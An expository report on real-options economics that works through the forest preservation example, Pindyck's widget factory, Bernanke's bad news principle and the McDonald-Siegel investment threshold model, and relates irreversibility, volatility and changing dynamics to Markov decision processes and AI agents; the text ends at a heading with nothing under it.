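# Volatility and the value of waiting: real-options theory and AI agents in changing environments

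## Irreversible choices, options and two meanings of "drift"

Real-options theory is a branch of economics about decisions that can be postponed but not undone. Its best-known result is that, under standard assumptions, keeping such a decision open is worth more when the payoff is less predictable. Economists worked this out for factories, oil fields and forests. Whether it also applies to other decision-makers, such as AI agents in changing environments, depends on what "uncertainty" and "waiting" mean, and both words can mean several things.

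*Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a government that can clear a forest for farmland or leave it standing. The government can predict the farm income fairly well, but it does not know what the forest is worth because the trees may contain valuable genetic information. It will know by the next period. In the chapter's figures, keeping the forest for both periods brings 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it brings 140 in either case. We also assume that the two outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest at once brings a guaranteed 200.

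If the government must make a permanent decision today, preservation is worth 190, the average of 320 and 60, so clearing, which is worth 200, is the better choice. If it can wait, it will keep the forest if it proves valuable (320, against 140 for clearing) and clear it if it proves poor (140, against 60 for keeping it). Waiting is therefore worth 230 on average, 30 more than clearing today. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the government compares only averages.

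### Irreversibility, net present value and the option to invest

A decision is irreversible if, when it turns out badly, the decision-maker cannot recover its cost or nobody can undo its effects. Total irreversibility is rare. The OECD chapter notes that a secondary forest may one day grow on cleared land and look much like the old one. In business, investments are usually irreversible because the equipment has only one use. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant. Its owner could sell it to another steel company, but if demand for steel has fallen, the plant is worth little to that company too. Money spent on advertising cannot be recovered either. Even office computers, which any firm could use, resell for well below their purchase price, and the costs of hiring, training and firing make a new employee a partly irreversible investment.

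The ordinary test for an investment does not account for this. It uses discounting, which converts future money into present money. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $110 next year is worth $100 today, because $100 in the bank would grow to $110. The net present value (NPV) of undertaking a project now is its discounted expected benefits minus its cost. Business students learn to invest whenever the NPV is positive. Pindyck objects that this rule compares investing now with never investing, and so gives wrong answers when a firm could also invest later.

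He likens the opportunity to invest to a call option, a financial contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price (the exercise price) during some period. Likewise, a firm with a possible project can pay its cost and receive an asset of uncertain value, or decline to pay if the asset loses value in the meantime. The firm can therefore benefit from a rise in the asset's value while avoiding much of the loss from a fall. Investing uses up this option, so a correct calculation adds the option's value to the money spent on the project.

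A project therefore has to do better than break even. The investment threshold is the project value at which committing becomes better than waiting, and economists often state it as a multiple of cost. If a factory costs 100 and the threshold is twice the cost, the firm should wait when the factory is worth 150, even though the NPV is 50.

A firm that waits forgoes a period's income, and it may lose the market to a rival or see a mineral lease expire. If these costs are high enough, the NPV rule applies again. The OECD chapter adds that delay gains nothing if time will not reduce the uncertainty. That is true of the gain from information, but delay can also be worthwhile for other reasons, such as when a project will be worth more next year.

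### Three kinds of change, and one awkward word

The forest holds a single piece of news. Most projects change in value all the time, and economists commonly describe the change with an equation:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here V is the value of the project and dV is its change over a very short time dt. The first term on the right is the expected change. In the second term, dz is a random shock that averages zero. With α at 3 per cent a year and σ at 20 per cent, a project worth 100 today has an expected value of about 103 in a year, and a result 20 higher or lower would not be unusual.

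Here σ is the volatility, the size of unpredictable movements in the project's value per unit of time, and α is the trend, the expected rate of growth. Both are constant in this equation. The investor doesn't know what V will be next year but does know its probability distribution, because the law that generates the movements is fixed and known to the investor.

A third kind of change is a change in that law. Suppose cleared land in a region has always made good farmland, but the rains then move elsewhere, and clearing land there now produces scrub. A decision-maker who keeps using the old odds will be wrong on average, which is not true of someone who merely faces a high σ.

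Economics and AI research use the word "drift" for different members of this group. In economics, drift is α, the expected growth rate. Wong (2008) uses "drift rate" in this sense in *On the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*. In AI research, drift usually means that the relation a system has learned between its inputs or actions and their outcomes no longer holds. A project can therefore have strong drift in the economic sense in a world whose rules never change, and a machine-learning system can face severe drift when nothing has grown or shrunk on average. This report uses the terms below to keep the three apart.

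| What changes | In economics | In AI research | Word used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value moves unpredictably, under a fixed and known law | volatility | noise, stochasticity | volatility (σ) |
| Value grows or shrinks at an expected rate | drift | trend | trend (α) |
| The law linking actions to outcomes changes over time | structural or regime change | drift, non-stationarity | changing dynamics |

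The distinction between the first and last rows of the table is not sharp. Economists often model changing dynamics with regimes, which are states of the environment that last for a while before another replaces them. One example is a period in which a cartel holds up the price of oil, which ends when the cartel collapses. The switching rate, h, is the probability per period that one regime gives way to the other; with h at 0.1 a year, a regime lasts ten years on average. An investor who knows h and the odds within each regime still faces a fixed and known law, one that includes the switches, but an investor who has never heard of the second regime does not. So whether an upheaval counts as more volatility or as changing dynamics depends partly on how much the decision-maker's model already includes.

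### Four things that "more waiting" can mean

Economists measure the effect of uncertainty on waiting in at least four ways: the value of the option, the investment threshold, the expected date of commitment, and the chance of committing before a given date. These measures need not rise and fall together, though people often switch between them as if they did.

The forest example shows that they do not. Suppose the valuable forest is worth 340 instead of 320 and the poor one 40 instead of 60. This is a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more dispersed but leaves their average the same, so permanent preservation is still worth 190. A government that waits gets either 340 or 140, an average of 240. The value of the opportunity has risen by 10, and so has the threshold, since clearing at once would have to bring more than 240, rather than 230, to beat waiting. Yet the chance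 that the government clears the forest by the next period is still one half. There is no expected date of clearing, because half the time the government never clears the forest.

The chance of committing can also fall. If immediate clearing had been worth 235, the government would have cleared the forest today before the spread but waited after it. The chance can also rise. Ha-Duong and Morel (2003), in *The real option with an absorbing barrier*, consider a project that is worth less than it costs and whose value has no trend. Without volatility, the value never changes and the firm never invests. With some volatility, the value may reach the threshold, so the probability of investment becomes positive even though the threshold is higher. Sarkar (2000), in *On the investment–uncertainty relationship in a real options model*, had already made the general point that greater uncertainty can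 raise the probability of investing.

Option value and actual investment can also move in opposite directions in practice. Pindyck gives the example of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and uncertainty about future prices grew. The companies cut their spending on development but paid more than ever for offshore leases, which are options to drill. He offers this as an illustration and does not test it against other explanations.

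There is no agreement on which measure best captures "investment". Wong uses the expected investment date when the firm is sure to invest eventually, and the probability of ever investing when it is not. *How to analyze the investment–uncertainty relationship in real option models?* argues that a probability is not the best measure. It matters more here to say which of the four a claim is about. "Uncertainty raises the value of waiting" is a claim about the worth of an opportunity, and is much safer than "uncertainty delays investment".

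### Where the idea came from, and two values with similar names

The theory has two origins. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked how a planner should decide whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and its environmental cost is uncertain. They found that standard cost-benefit analysis undervalues preservation because it ignores what the planner will learn later. Arrow and Fisher called the missing value quasi-option value. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older "option value" in environmental economics, which depends on people's aversion to risk and can be negative.

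The other line of research began in finance. Stewart Myers coined the term "real option" in 1977, and in 1986 Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel treated the timing of an investment as an option that never expires. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gathered this literature in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. The literature introduced a second measure of what waiting is worth.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines both exactly. The quasi-option value is the gain from learning for a decision-maker who does not commit today. In the forest example with its original numbers, a government that waits and learns gets 230. One that waits without learning does best to preserve the forest, which yields 190, so the quasi-option value is 40. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the difference between the best the decision-maker can do with the right to wait (230) and the best available when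 the choice is now or never (200, from clearing), which is 30.

Fisher himself once mistakenly equated the two values. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that waiting has value only because one learns in the meantime, and that the information has value only because one can still wait. His algebra is wrong because each value is a difference between two "best available" amounts, and he cancelled the terms for immediate development. Those terms cancel only if immediate development loses both comparisons. In the forest example it wins one of them, 200 to 190, so the two values differ by 10.

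Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected the proof. They split the Dixit-Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and the gain or loss from postponement even without new information, which here is a loss of 10. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher later conceded that the Dixit-Pindyck and quasi-option values are equal only in special cases.

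The difference matters to anyone using either value to decide whether to wait. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing with equal odds, so its NPV is 1. Someone who waits one period will invest only in the good case, for a net gain of 3 half the time, but must discount that gain. If a unit of benefit next period is worth 0.9 today, waiting is worth 1.35 and is better than investing now. If it is worth only 0.5, waiting is worth 0.75 and investing now is better. The quasi-option value is positive in both cases (0.45 and 0.25), because information never hurts someone who has already decided to wait. The Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.35 in the first case and zero in the second. A positive Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore enough reason to wait, while a positive quasi-option value must first be weighed against the gain from investing now rather than later.

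Writers still use these terms loosely. The end of the OECD chapter, for example, calls what is in effect Dixit and Pindyck's formula "quasi-option value". In this report, "the value of waiting" means the Dixit-Pindyck quantity, which is how much more the right to decide later is worth than having to decide now or never.

### Markov decision processes

Computer scientists have their own standard description of a decision-maker, the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a reward in each state, and fixed transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in a given state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected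 sum of discounted rewards. That sum is the optimal value of the starting state.

The forest example can be written as an MDP with four states: a forest of unknown worth, a forest known to be valuable, a forest known to be poor, and farmland. Waiting in the first state leads to the second or third with equal probability. Clearing leads to farmland, and in an MDP this is irreversible simply because no action leads back. The theorems on whether AI agents tend to seek power also use MDPs. In them, an agent's power in a state is roughly its average optimal value there across many possible goals.

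An MDP's transition probabilities are fixed, so its dynamics do not change in the sense defined above, however random they are. To model changing dynamics, a modeller must either include the regime in the state, with its own switching rate, or drop the assumption of fixed probabilities.

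## A factory whose price will be settled next year

The payoffs in the forest example were fixed. Pindyck works through a business case where they depend on a price, so we can vary the uncertainty and see how the decision changes. A firm can build a widget factory at once for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever and costs nothing to run. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal odds, and then stay there forever. The interest rate is 10 per cent.

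If the firm builds now, it sells one widget this year for $100 and expects to receive $100 on average in every later year. An income of $100 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $1,000 today, because $1,000 in the bank would earn $100 a year. The factory is therefore worth $1,100 and the NPV is $300, so the firm should build under the NPV rule.

If the firm waits a year, it can see the price before deciding. At $150 the factory will be worth $1,650 ($150 from one immediate sale and $1,500 from all later ones), so the firm builds and gains $850. At $50 the factory will be worth only $550, so the firm doesn't build. The average gain is $425 next year, which is worth $386 today. This is $86 more than the gain from building now, and that difference is the value of waiting. A firm that builds today spends $800 and gives up an opportunity worth $386, a total of $1,186 for a factory worth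 $1,100.

### Why hedging does not change the answer

Pindyck considers whether insurance against a fall in the price would let the firm build today instead of waiting. Suppose the firm can sell widget futures, contracts to deliver widgets next year at a price agreed now, and the agreed price is $100, the average of the two possible prices.

Next year the factory will be worth 11 times the price of a widget, either $1,650 or $550. If the firm builds now and sells futures for 11 widgets, it loses $550 on the contracts when the price rises and gains $550 when it falls. (Pindyck's text has 5 widgets, but his values require 11.) Factory and contracts together are worth $1,100 next year in either case, so the firm has removed the risk. But the NPV is still $300, because the contracts gain nothing on average. They also do not recover the firm's $800 if the factory turns out not to have been worth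 building.

The firm can also hedge the decision to wait. The opportunity will be worth either $850 or nothing next year, and futures for 8.5 widgets turn that into a certain $425, which is worth $386 today. The choice is then between a sure $300 and a sure $386, so waiting is better however averse to risk the investor is.

Pindyck uses the same 8.5 widgets to value the opportunity the way a trader would value a share option. A riskless combination of assets must earn the riskless interest rate, and that holds here only if the opportunity is worth $386. This method requires a market in widgets, or in something whose price moves with theirs. Without one, the firm can still compare the two NPVs directly, as above.

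### A wider spread with the same average

The price could instead rise or fall by a different percentage, the same in both directions. Changing the percentage this way is called a mean-preserving spread, because the average price stays the same. Building now is still worth $300, since its NPV depends only on that average, but the value of waiting changes.

| Size of price move | Price next year | NPV of building now | Worth of waiting a year | Gain from waiting | Investment threshold (multiple of cost) |
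|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $125 or $75 | $300 | $273 | −$27 | 1.26 |
| 50% | $150 or $50 | $300 | $386 | $86 | 1.71 |
| 75% | $175 or $25 | $300 | $511 | $211 | 2.67 |

With a 25 per cent move, waiting is a mistake. Even if the price fell to $75, the factory would be worth $825 next year, more than its cost, so the firm would build whichever way the price moved. Waiting would lose it this year's $100 and save it only $73, from paying the $800 a year later.

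Waiting is better than building today only if the price can move by more than about 33 per cent either way. If it can move by between about 27 and 33 per cent, the news would change the firm's decision, but the firm should still build today. For example, if the price can move by 30 per cent, a firm that waited would decline to build at $70, but the loss it would avoid is smaller than the cost of the delay. Extra uncertainty therefore adds nothing to the value of waiting until the possible move reaches about 33 per cent, after which each further percentage point adds $5.

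The thresholds in the last column come from varying the cost of the factory. Pindyck finds that with the 50 per cent move, the firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. The factory is worth $1,100 today, so the threshold is 1,100/642, or 1.71. The other two thresholds are calculated the same way. At a cost of $800, the factory is worth 1.375 times its cost, which meets the threshold only in the first row.

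The chance of committing by next year falls from 100% in the first row to 50% in the second and third. As with the forest, it does not change in step with the threshold.

Pindyck also varies the probability of a price rise. If next year's price will be either $150 or $50, waiting is better until that probability reaches 88 per cent. At 80 per cent, building now has an NPV of $600, three quarters of the factory's cost, but waiting is still slightly better at $618.

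The NPV stays at $300 in every row because the factory makes one widget whatever the price. If the firm could hire workers and make more widgets when the price was high, it would gain more from a price rise than it lost from an equal fall, so a wider spread would increase its average profit. The economist Caballero points to work by Richard Hartman and Andrew Abel in which greater price uncertainty raises investment for this reason. The firms in that work can expand or shrink at similar cost, whereas the widget firm cannot undo what it has built.

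### The bad news principle

The table suggests that uncertainty in general makes waiting attractive. The algebra is more specific. Call the two possible prices H and L, still with equal odds. Then, in today's dollars:

worth of building now = 100 − 800 + 5H + 5L

worth of waiting = 5H − 364

gain from waiting = 336 − 5L

The 364 is half of $800, discounted because it is paid a year later. The high price enters the first two lines in the same way, so it cancels out in the third. The formula holds when L is below about $73 and H is above it. At that price, the factory would be worth exactly its cost next year.

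Suppose the government caps the price of a widget at $120, so that the good outcome is $120 instead of $150. The NPV of building now falls from $300 to $150 and the NPV of waiting falls from $386 to $236, so waiting is still worth $86 more. If the good price were $300, building now would be worth $1,050 and waiting $1,136, which is also a difference of $86. A higher good price makes the opportunity more valuable but doesn't give the firm any more reason to wait.

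Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains why. After good news the firm sells at the high price whether it built early or late, so those sales don't affect the choice of when to build. The two policies differ before good news arrives, when an early builder earns some income and a late builder saves by paying later. Maoz extends the argument to a firm whose profit steps up or down in every period, and finds that profits above the entry threshold do not affect that threshold. A tax or price ceiling that affects only very high profits can therefore reduce a project's value without delaying it.

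In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, gave a rule for this decision. An investor should invest now if and only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. The size of the mistake is the amount the investor would then pay to be able to choose again.

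For the widget factory, the cost of delay is $27.27, which is the $100 of lost income less the $72.73 saved by paying later. The probability that the firm will regret building is one half. If it does, it owns a factory worth $550 that cost $800, a loss of $250 next year or $227.27 today. The expected loss is half of $227.27, or $113.64. This exceeds the cost of delay by the $86 found earlier, so the firm should wait. With a 25 per cent price move, the firm would not regret building, so any positive cost of delay makes building now the better choice.

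Bernanke called this asymmetry the "bad news principle" when he published the paper in a journal in 1983. The principle requires a different definition of increased uncertainty from the mean-preserving spread, and the 1980 version already contains one, the negative spread. It concerns only the states of the world in which the investor would regret having committed, and places no condition on the good outcomes. One distribution is a negative spread of another if, for every size of regret, the chance of a regret at least that large is no smaller, and for some size it is larger. Bernanke proves that an investor who was indifferent between committing and waiting will wait after a negative spread, provided the cost of delay is unchanged. The proof holds whether the investor likes or dislikes risk, since returns can be measured in the investor's own satisfaction instead of dollars.

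Waiting can become the better choice even when average prospects improve. Suppose the forecast for next year's widget price changes from $130 or $70 to $200 or $50. The NPV of building now rises from $300 to $550, but the value of waiting rises more, from $286 to $636. The firm should therefore build now under the first forecast and wait under the second. A manager who looked only at the NPV of building now would think the case for doing so had become much stronger.

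So in this example, a wider spread favours waiting because it makes the bad outcome worse. If uncertainty rose only because the good outcome got better, the firm's decision would not change.

This holds for a project that is already worth undertaking. If the chance of a price rise to $150 is only 10 per cent, building now has an NPV of −$100, and a firm that had to decide now or never would not build. The right to wait is worth $77, all of which comes from the possible rise. If the high price were $200, that right would be worth $127. Good news can thus add to the value of waiting, even though it never makes a firm wait when it would otherwise build today.

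*Real options and the universal bad news principle* extends Bernanke's idea to payoffs that move continuously, where the rule for investing depends on the payoff's record lows.

### Do people follow it?

List and Haigh (2010), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, tested the principle on students and on professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. They offered contracts that cost 10 units. Someone who bought at once received 3 units immediately and, later, either a high payoff (12, 16 or 20) or a low one (1, 5 or 7), with equal odds. Someone who waited gave up the 3 units but learned the payoff before deciding whether to buy. By Bernanke's rule, a buyer should wait when the low payoff is 1 and buy at once when it is 5 or 7, whatever the high payoff is.

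The students' choices came fairly close to this. With the high payoff at 16, 21 per cent of them bought at once when the low payoff was 1, 52 per cent when it was 5 and 91 per cent when it was 7. Changes in the high payoff made no statistically significant difference in any of the direct comparisons. A regression that allowed for repeated choices by the same student did show some response to the high payoff, but it was less than a third as strong as the response to the low payoff. The traders also reacted to the low payoff, though less sharply than the students, and showed no detectable reaction to the high one.

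Loss aversion could also explain this pattern. Many people feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and they too would concentrate on the low payoff, even without considering the value of waiting. List and Haigh recruited traders partly because earlier research had found less loss aversion among professionals. They also ran a version in which every payoff was a loss, where loss aversion and the options model lead to different predictions. In that version, 42 of 75 students chose the option with the higher expected value in all nine questions. The results favour the options model over the plain NPV rule, but people did not follow the options model exactly. When the payoffs were 16 and 1, 42 per cent of the traders bought at once, though waiting was worth twice as much on average.

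### What the example assumes

The assumption that the firm cannot get its $800 back is stronger than it needs to be. If the firm could sell the building and machines next year for some other use, it should still wait unless they would fetch more than $740. At that price, it would lose $60 on resale half the time, which is enough to match the cost of delay. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, conclude more broadly that an option to disinvest later raises the incentive to invest now, while an option to expand later generally lowers it.

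The example is also simplified in that the firm gets only one piece of news, next year's price, and has nothing more to learn after that. Pindyck notes that the price could instead keep changing, for instance from $150 to $225 or $75, and that the same method would work with longer algebra.

The firm knows when the news will come. The longer the price stays at $100 before the same rise or fall, the less waiting for the news is worth. Waiting is worth $351 if the delay is two years, $319 if it is three and $290 if it is four. With a four-year delay, waiting is worth less than building today, so the firm should build today.

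The value of waiting depends heavily on the price change being permanent. Suppose the price rose to $150 or fell to $50 for a single year and then returned to $100. Even after the fall, the factory would be worth $1,050 next year, so the firm would never regret having built it and should not wait. The value of waiting is zero, even though the price moves just as far next year as in the original example. Bernanke's own main example, an energy cartel that may or may not survive, lies between these two cases.

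Finally, a firm that waits learns the price for free. It loses a year's income, but it learns as much as it would if it were already in the market. If learning the price cost more than $86 in today's money, the firm should build now. If only firms with a factory could learn the price, waiting would bring no information.

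## A project whose value never stops fluctuating

The widget firm could learn the one thing it didn't know by waiting a year. The owner of an oil lease can see what the project would be worth today, but its value never stops changing, so she can't wait for the uncertainty to end. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) works out when such an owner should commit. It opens with the example of a canal through Everglades National Park, which a government can postpone indefinitely but cannot build without irreparably damaging the ecology. The paper is an early version of McDonald and Siegel's 1986 article, and both Pindyck's article and Dixit and Pindyck's book build on its model.

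In the model, a firm may pay a fixed cost I once, at any time, to receive a project worth V. The value follows the equation from the first section, dV = αV dt + σV dz, called geometric Brownian motion. The random shock in each short interval is independent of earlier ones. Because the changes are percentages of V, a large project moves by more dollars than a small one, and the value never becomes negative. Independent shocks partly cancel out, so the spread of possible values grows with the square root of time. With no trend and a volatility of 20 per cent, a project worth $100 today has about a two-in-three chance of being worth between $80 and $120 in a year, and between $62 and $138 in four years.

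The firm knows the current V, but however long it waits, it never knows what V will be in the future. It therefore needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Because the opportunity never expires and V's law of motion never changes, a firm with a project worth $150 faces the same decision next year as it would in thirty years. The rule can then be a single number, V*, and the firm invests as soon as V reaches it.

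As before, a firm that waits goes without the project's income. Pindyck compares this to an apartment building, whose owner earns rent as well as any rise in the building's price. The payout rate, δ, is the project's yearly income as a share of V. If investors are indifferent to risk, the two parts of the return must add up to the interest rate r, so r = α + δ. The main example below has I = $100 and sets r and δ both at 4 per cent, so the trend α is zero. The payout rate must be above zero, because otherwise waiting would cost nothing and the firm would never invest, however valuable the project became.

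### What the opportunity is worth while the firm waits

Let F(V) be the value of the opportunity when the project is worth V. The opportunity pays no income, so its holder gains only if F rises. For the holder to earn the interest rate, the expected rise must equal the interest on F:

rF dt = E[dF]

This is the Bellman equation for the problem. It is named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who solved problems involving decisions over time by relating the value of a position now to its expected value a moment later.

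In the main example, with a volatility of 20 per cent, the value of the opportunity is F = V²/400, where V is the value of the project. When V is $100, the opportunity is worth $25. If V rises by 20 per cent to $120, the opportunity is worth $36, and if V falls by 20 per cent to $80, it is worth $16. The average is $26, a gain of $1, or 4 per cent, even though the project's average value is still $100. The opportunity gains on average because its value rises more steeply as V increases, so it gains $11 when V rises but loses only $9 when V falls.

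Itô's lemma, a rule for calculating with random processes of this kind, gives the general form:

E[dF] = αVF′ dt + ½σ²V²F″ dt

F′ is the slope of the curve and F″ its curvature, the rate at which the slope increases. In ordinary calculus the second term would vanish over a very short interval. Here a typical shock is proportional to the square root of dt, so its square is proportional to dt and the term stays. It is the only place where volatility enters, and volatility matters there only because the curve bends. Putting the two equations together gives

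½σ²V²F″ + αVF′ − rF = 0

Pindyck also derives the equation by the hedging method he used for the widget factory. At V = $100, the slope of F is one half. Suppose an investor holds the opportunity and sells short half of the project, or of some security that moves exactly with it. This position is worth $25 − $50 = −$25. If V rises to $120, it is worth $36 − $60 = −$24, and if V falls to $80, it is worth $16 − $40 = −$24. The investor gains $1 either way but must pay the lender of the security $2 to replace the 4 per cent income on $50. The net loss is a certain $1, which equals the interest on the $25 that the investor in effect owes.

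In the resulting equation, r − δ replaces α, and neither a forecast of the trend nor anyone's attitude to risk appears. But as with the widgets, the method needs a traded asset that moves with V, and a new product unlike any other may have none. The Bellman equation then still works for any chosen discount rate, but no theory determines which rate is correct.

### Where the waiting stops

The equation holds only while the firm waits. Three further conditions fix the solution:

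F(0) = 0

F(V*) = V* − I

F′(V*) = 1

If the project's value reached zero, it would stay there, so the right to buy the project would be worthless. At the threshold, the firm gives up the opportunity and receives the project's value minus its cost, so the two must be equal. The last condition, smooth pasting, makes the curve F meet the line V − I without a kink.

To solve the equation, try F = aV^β, where a and β are constants. Then VF′ is β times F and V²F″ is β(β − 1) times F, so F drops out and leaves a quadratic:

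½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − r = 0

One root is negative. It would make the opportunity infinitely valuable as V approached zero, which the first condition rules out. The other root is greater than 1 as long as α is less than r. The remaining two conditions then give

V* = βI/(β − 1)

F(V) = (V* − I)(V/V*)^β for V below V*

In the main example σ² is 0.04, so β(β − 1) = 2 and β = 2. The threshold is $200, twice the cost. A project worth $150 has an NPV of $50, but the right to wait is worth $56.25, so the firm should wait. When the project is worth $200, its NPV and the value of the right to wait are both $100.

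Smooth pasting makes $200 the best threshold. Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997) reach the same answer in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* by treating the choice of threshold as a trade-off between a larger gain and an earlier one. A firm that waits to invest until V reaches some threshold V′ gains V′ − I when it invests. The value of this today is the gain multiplied by the expected discount factor, (V/V′)^β, which allows for both the delay and the chance that V never reaches V′. Starting from $100, a threshold of $150 is worth 50 × 0.444, or $22.20. A threshold of $200 is worth 100 × 0.25, or $25, and one of $250 is worth 150 × 0.16, or $24.

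They compare choosing the threshold to a shop setting a price. A higher price brings a larger margin on fewer sales, and a higher threshold brings a larger gain with a smaller discount factor. Raising the threshold by 1 per cent lowers the discount factor by about β per cent, just as raising a price reduces sales according to the elasticity of demand. At the best threshold, the gain is 1/β of the project's value, which here is one half. This threshold doesn't depend on where V starts, so a firm that makes its plan at $100 and reconsiders at $150 will keep the same threshold.

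If the firm chooses the wrong threshold, the curve has a kink there. Suppose it plans to invest at $150. Just below that point, the value of its plan has a slope of 0.67, while the line V − I has a slope of 1. When V reaches $150, the firm would do better to wait a little longer, because it would gain a dollar for each dollar V rose and lose only 67 cents for each dollar V fell. A firm that plans to invest at $250 waits too long. At $240 its plan is worth about $138, but investing at once would give it $140.

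Arkin and Slastnikov (2015), in *Variational View to Optimal Stopping Problems for Diffusion Processes and Threshold Strategies*, show that smooth pasting is, in general, the first-order condition for the best threshold. A first-order condition can also hold at a point that is not the maximum, and they construct a payoff for which it gives the wrong answer. Economists often assume this cannot happen. Here the condition does give the maximum, since Wong shows that the value of the plan rises with the threshold up to V* and falls beyond it.

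The costs and benefits of delay balance at the threshold, as they did in Bernanke's rule. A firm that waits a year at $200 forgoes $8 of income and saves $4 of interest on the money it hasn't spent, so delay has a net cost of $4. The benefit of waiting, given by the curvature term ½σ²V²F″, is also $4 a year there. At $300, delay would have a net cost of $8, and the project would have to lose a third of its value before waiting was as good as investing.

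### What happens when volatility rises

Suppose σ increases while r and α stay the same. Since β is greater than 1, the term ½σ²β(β − 1) is positive and grows with σ, so at the old β the left side of the quadratic is now above zero. The left side increases with β in this range, so β must fall to return it to zero. As β falls towards 1, β/(β − 1) rises, and so does the threshold.

The value of the opportunity rises as well. For any threshold V′ above the present V, V/V′ is less than 1, so a smaller β makes the expected discount factor larger. In the main example, a dollar payable when the project has doubled in value is worth 10 cents today at 10 per cent volatility, 25 cents at 20 per cent and 34 cents at 30 per cent. The firm would therefore be better off even if it kept its old threshold, and choosing a new one can only increase the gain.

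| Volatility (σ) | β | Investment threshold (multiple of cost) | Value of the opportunity when V = I = $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 | $12.90 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 | $25.00 |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 | $35.90 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 | $45.20 |

In every row the NPV of investing now is zero, so the last column shows only the value of waiting. These volatilities are not extreme. Pindyck regards 20 or 30 per cent a year as conservative for many projects, and Ha-Duong and Morel report that Dixit and Pindyck's book takes 4 per cent for both rates and 20 per cent for volatility as sensible orders of magnitude. As σ grows without limit, β approaches 1 and the project value needed to justify investing becomes infinite. As σ shrinks to zero, the threshold in this trendless example falls to the cost of the investment, and the ordinary NPV rule is correct.

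McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb is that the threshold is exactly twice the cost if the trend α is zero and the variance σ² equals the interest rate r. Under those conditions the quadratic reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, whatever r is. The main example meets them, because its volatility of 20 per cent gives a variance of 0.04, equal to its interest rate of 4 per cent. Without a trend, the multiple depends only on the ratio of variance to interest rate. McDonald and Siegel compare their variances with that of the stock market, which they put at 0.04. For a project that volatile, the threshold is 2.62 times cost at an interest rate of 2 per cent and 1.86 times cost at 5 per cent.

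They explain the effect of variance by the investor's potential gains. A very bad surprise hurts the holder of an opportunity no more than a moderately bad one, since she does not invest in either case, while a very good surprise is worth more than a moderately good one. This explains why higher variance makes the opportunity more valuable. They use the same argument to explain why higher variance raises the threshold, but it is less satisfactory there. Bernanke's bad news principle implies that only the larger falls give a firm at the threshold more reason to wait. This is hard to see under geometric Brownian motion because a higher σ enlarges the rises and the falls together.

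### What the result takes for granted

The law of motion is fixed and the firm knows it, so the firm learns nothing about α or σ from watching V. (If it had to estimate the trend, a rise in V would also be evidence that the trend was high, and the problem would be different.) "Higher volatility" here therefore means that one firm's σ is permanently higher than another's, say 30 per cent rather than 20, and neither firm expects its σ to change. The theorem shows the effect of larger fluctuations under a fixed law and doesn't cover a law that changes.

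The opportunity also lasts forever, and nobody can take it away. McDonald and Siegel's first example of such a firm is a monopolist with a patent or a trade secret. But a patent expires, and on its last day the firm should invest if the project is worth more than its cost. No exact formula exists for opportunities with a deadline, so Cappuccio and Moretto (2001), in *Comments on the investment-uncertainty relationship in a real option model*, use an approximation. Their threshold lies between the cost and the threshold for an opportunity without a deadline. The risk of sudden loss and trends in the value need separate treatment.

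Not every project's value moves the way V does here. Pindyck points out that if a factory can shut down whenever the price falls below its running costs, its value does not follow geometric Brownian motion, even if the price does. Dixit and colleagues consider a value that tends to return to a normal level. Such a value is unlikely to rise far above normal, so a firm has less reason to wait for it to do so. McDonald and Siegel let the cost fluctuate too. The firm should then invest when the ratio of value to cost reaches a fixed level. Only the ratio's volatility matters, so movements that change value and cost in the same proportion give no reason to wait. Dammann and Ferrari (2021), in *On an Irreversible Investment Problem with Two-Factor Uncertainty*, study a plant that makes two products whose prices fluctuate independently. The boundary between waiting and investing is then a curve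 rather than a single number, and the higher the price of one product, the lower the price of the other at which the firm should build.

Finally, the effect of changing one parameter can depend on which others are held constant. Suppose the interest rate r rises from 4 to 8 per cent, with volatility at 20 per cent. Pindyck keeps the payout rate δ at 4 per cent, and the threshold rises from 2.00 to 2.78 times cost, because delaying the investment now reduces the present value of its cost much more. McDonald and Siegel keep the trend α at zero, so the payout rate has to rise to 8 per cent. Waiting then means giving up twice as much income, and the threshold falls to 1.64.

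The same choice arises for volatility when investors demand a higher return for bearing risk. The required return is the interest rate plus a risk premium, and it must still equal α + δ. If higher volatility σ raises the premium, either the trend α or the payout rate δ must rise. If investors are indifferent to risk, there is no premium and neither has to change. Dixit and Pindyck hold the payout rate constant, and Wong confirms that under that assumption higher volatility always raises the threshold.

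### Three qualifications

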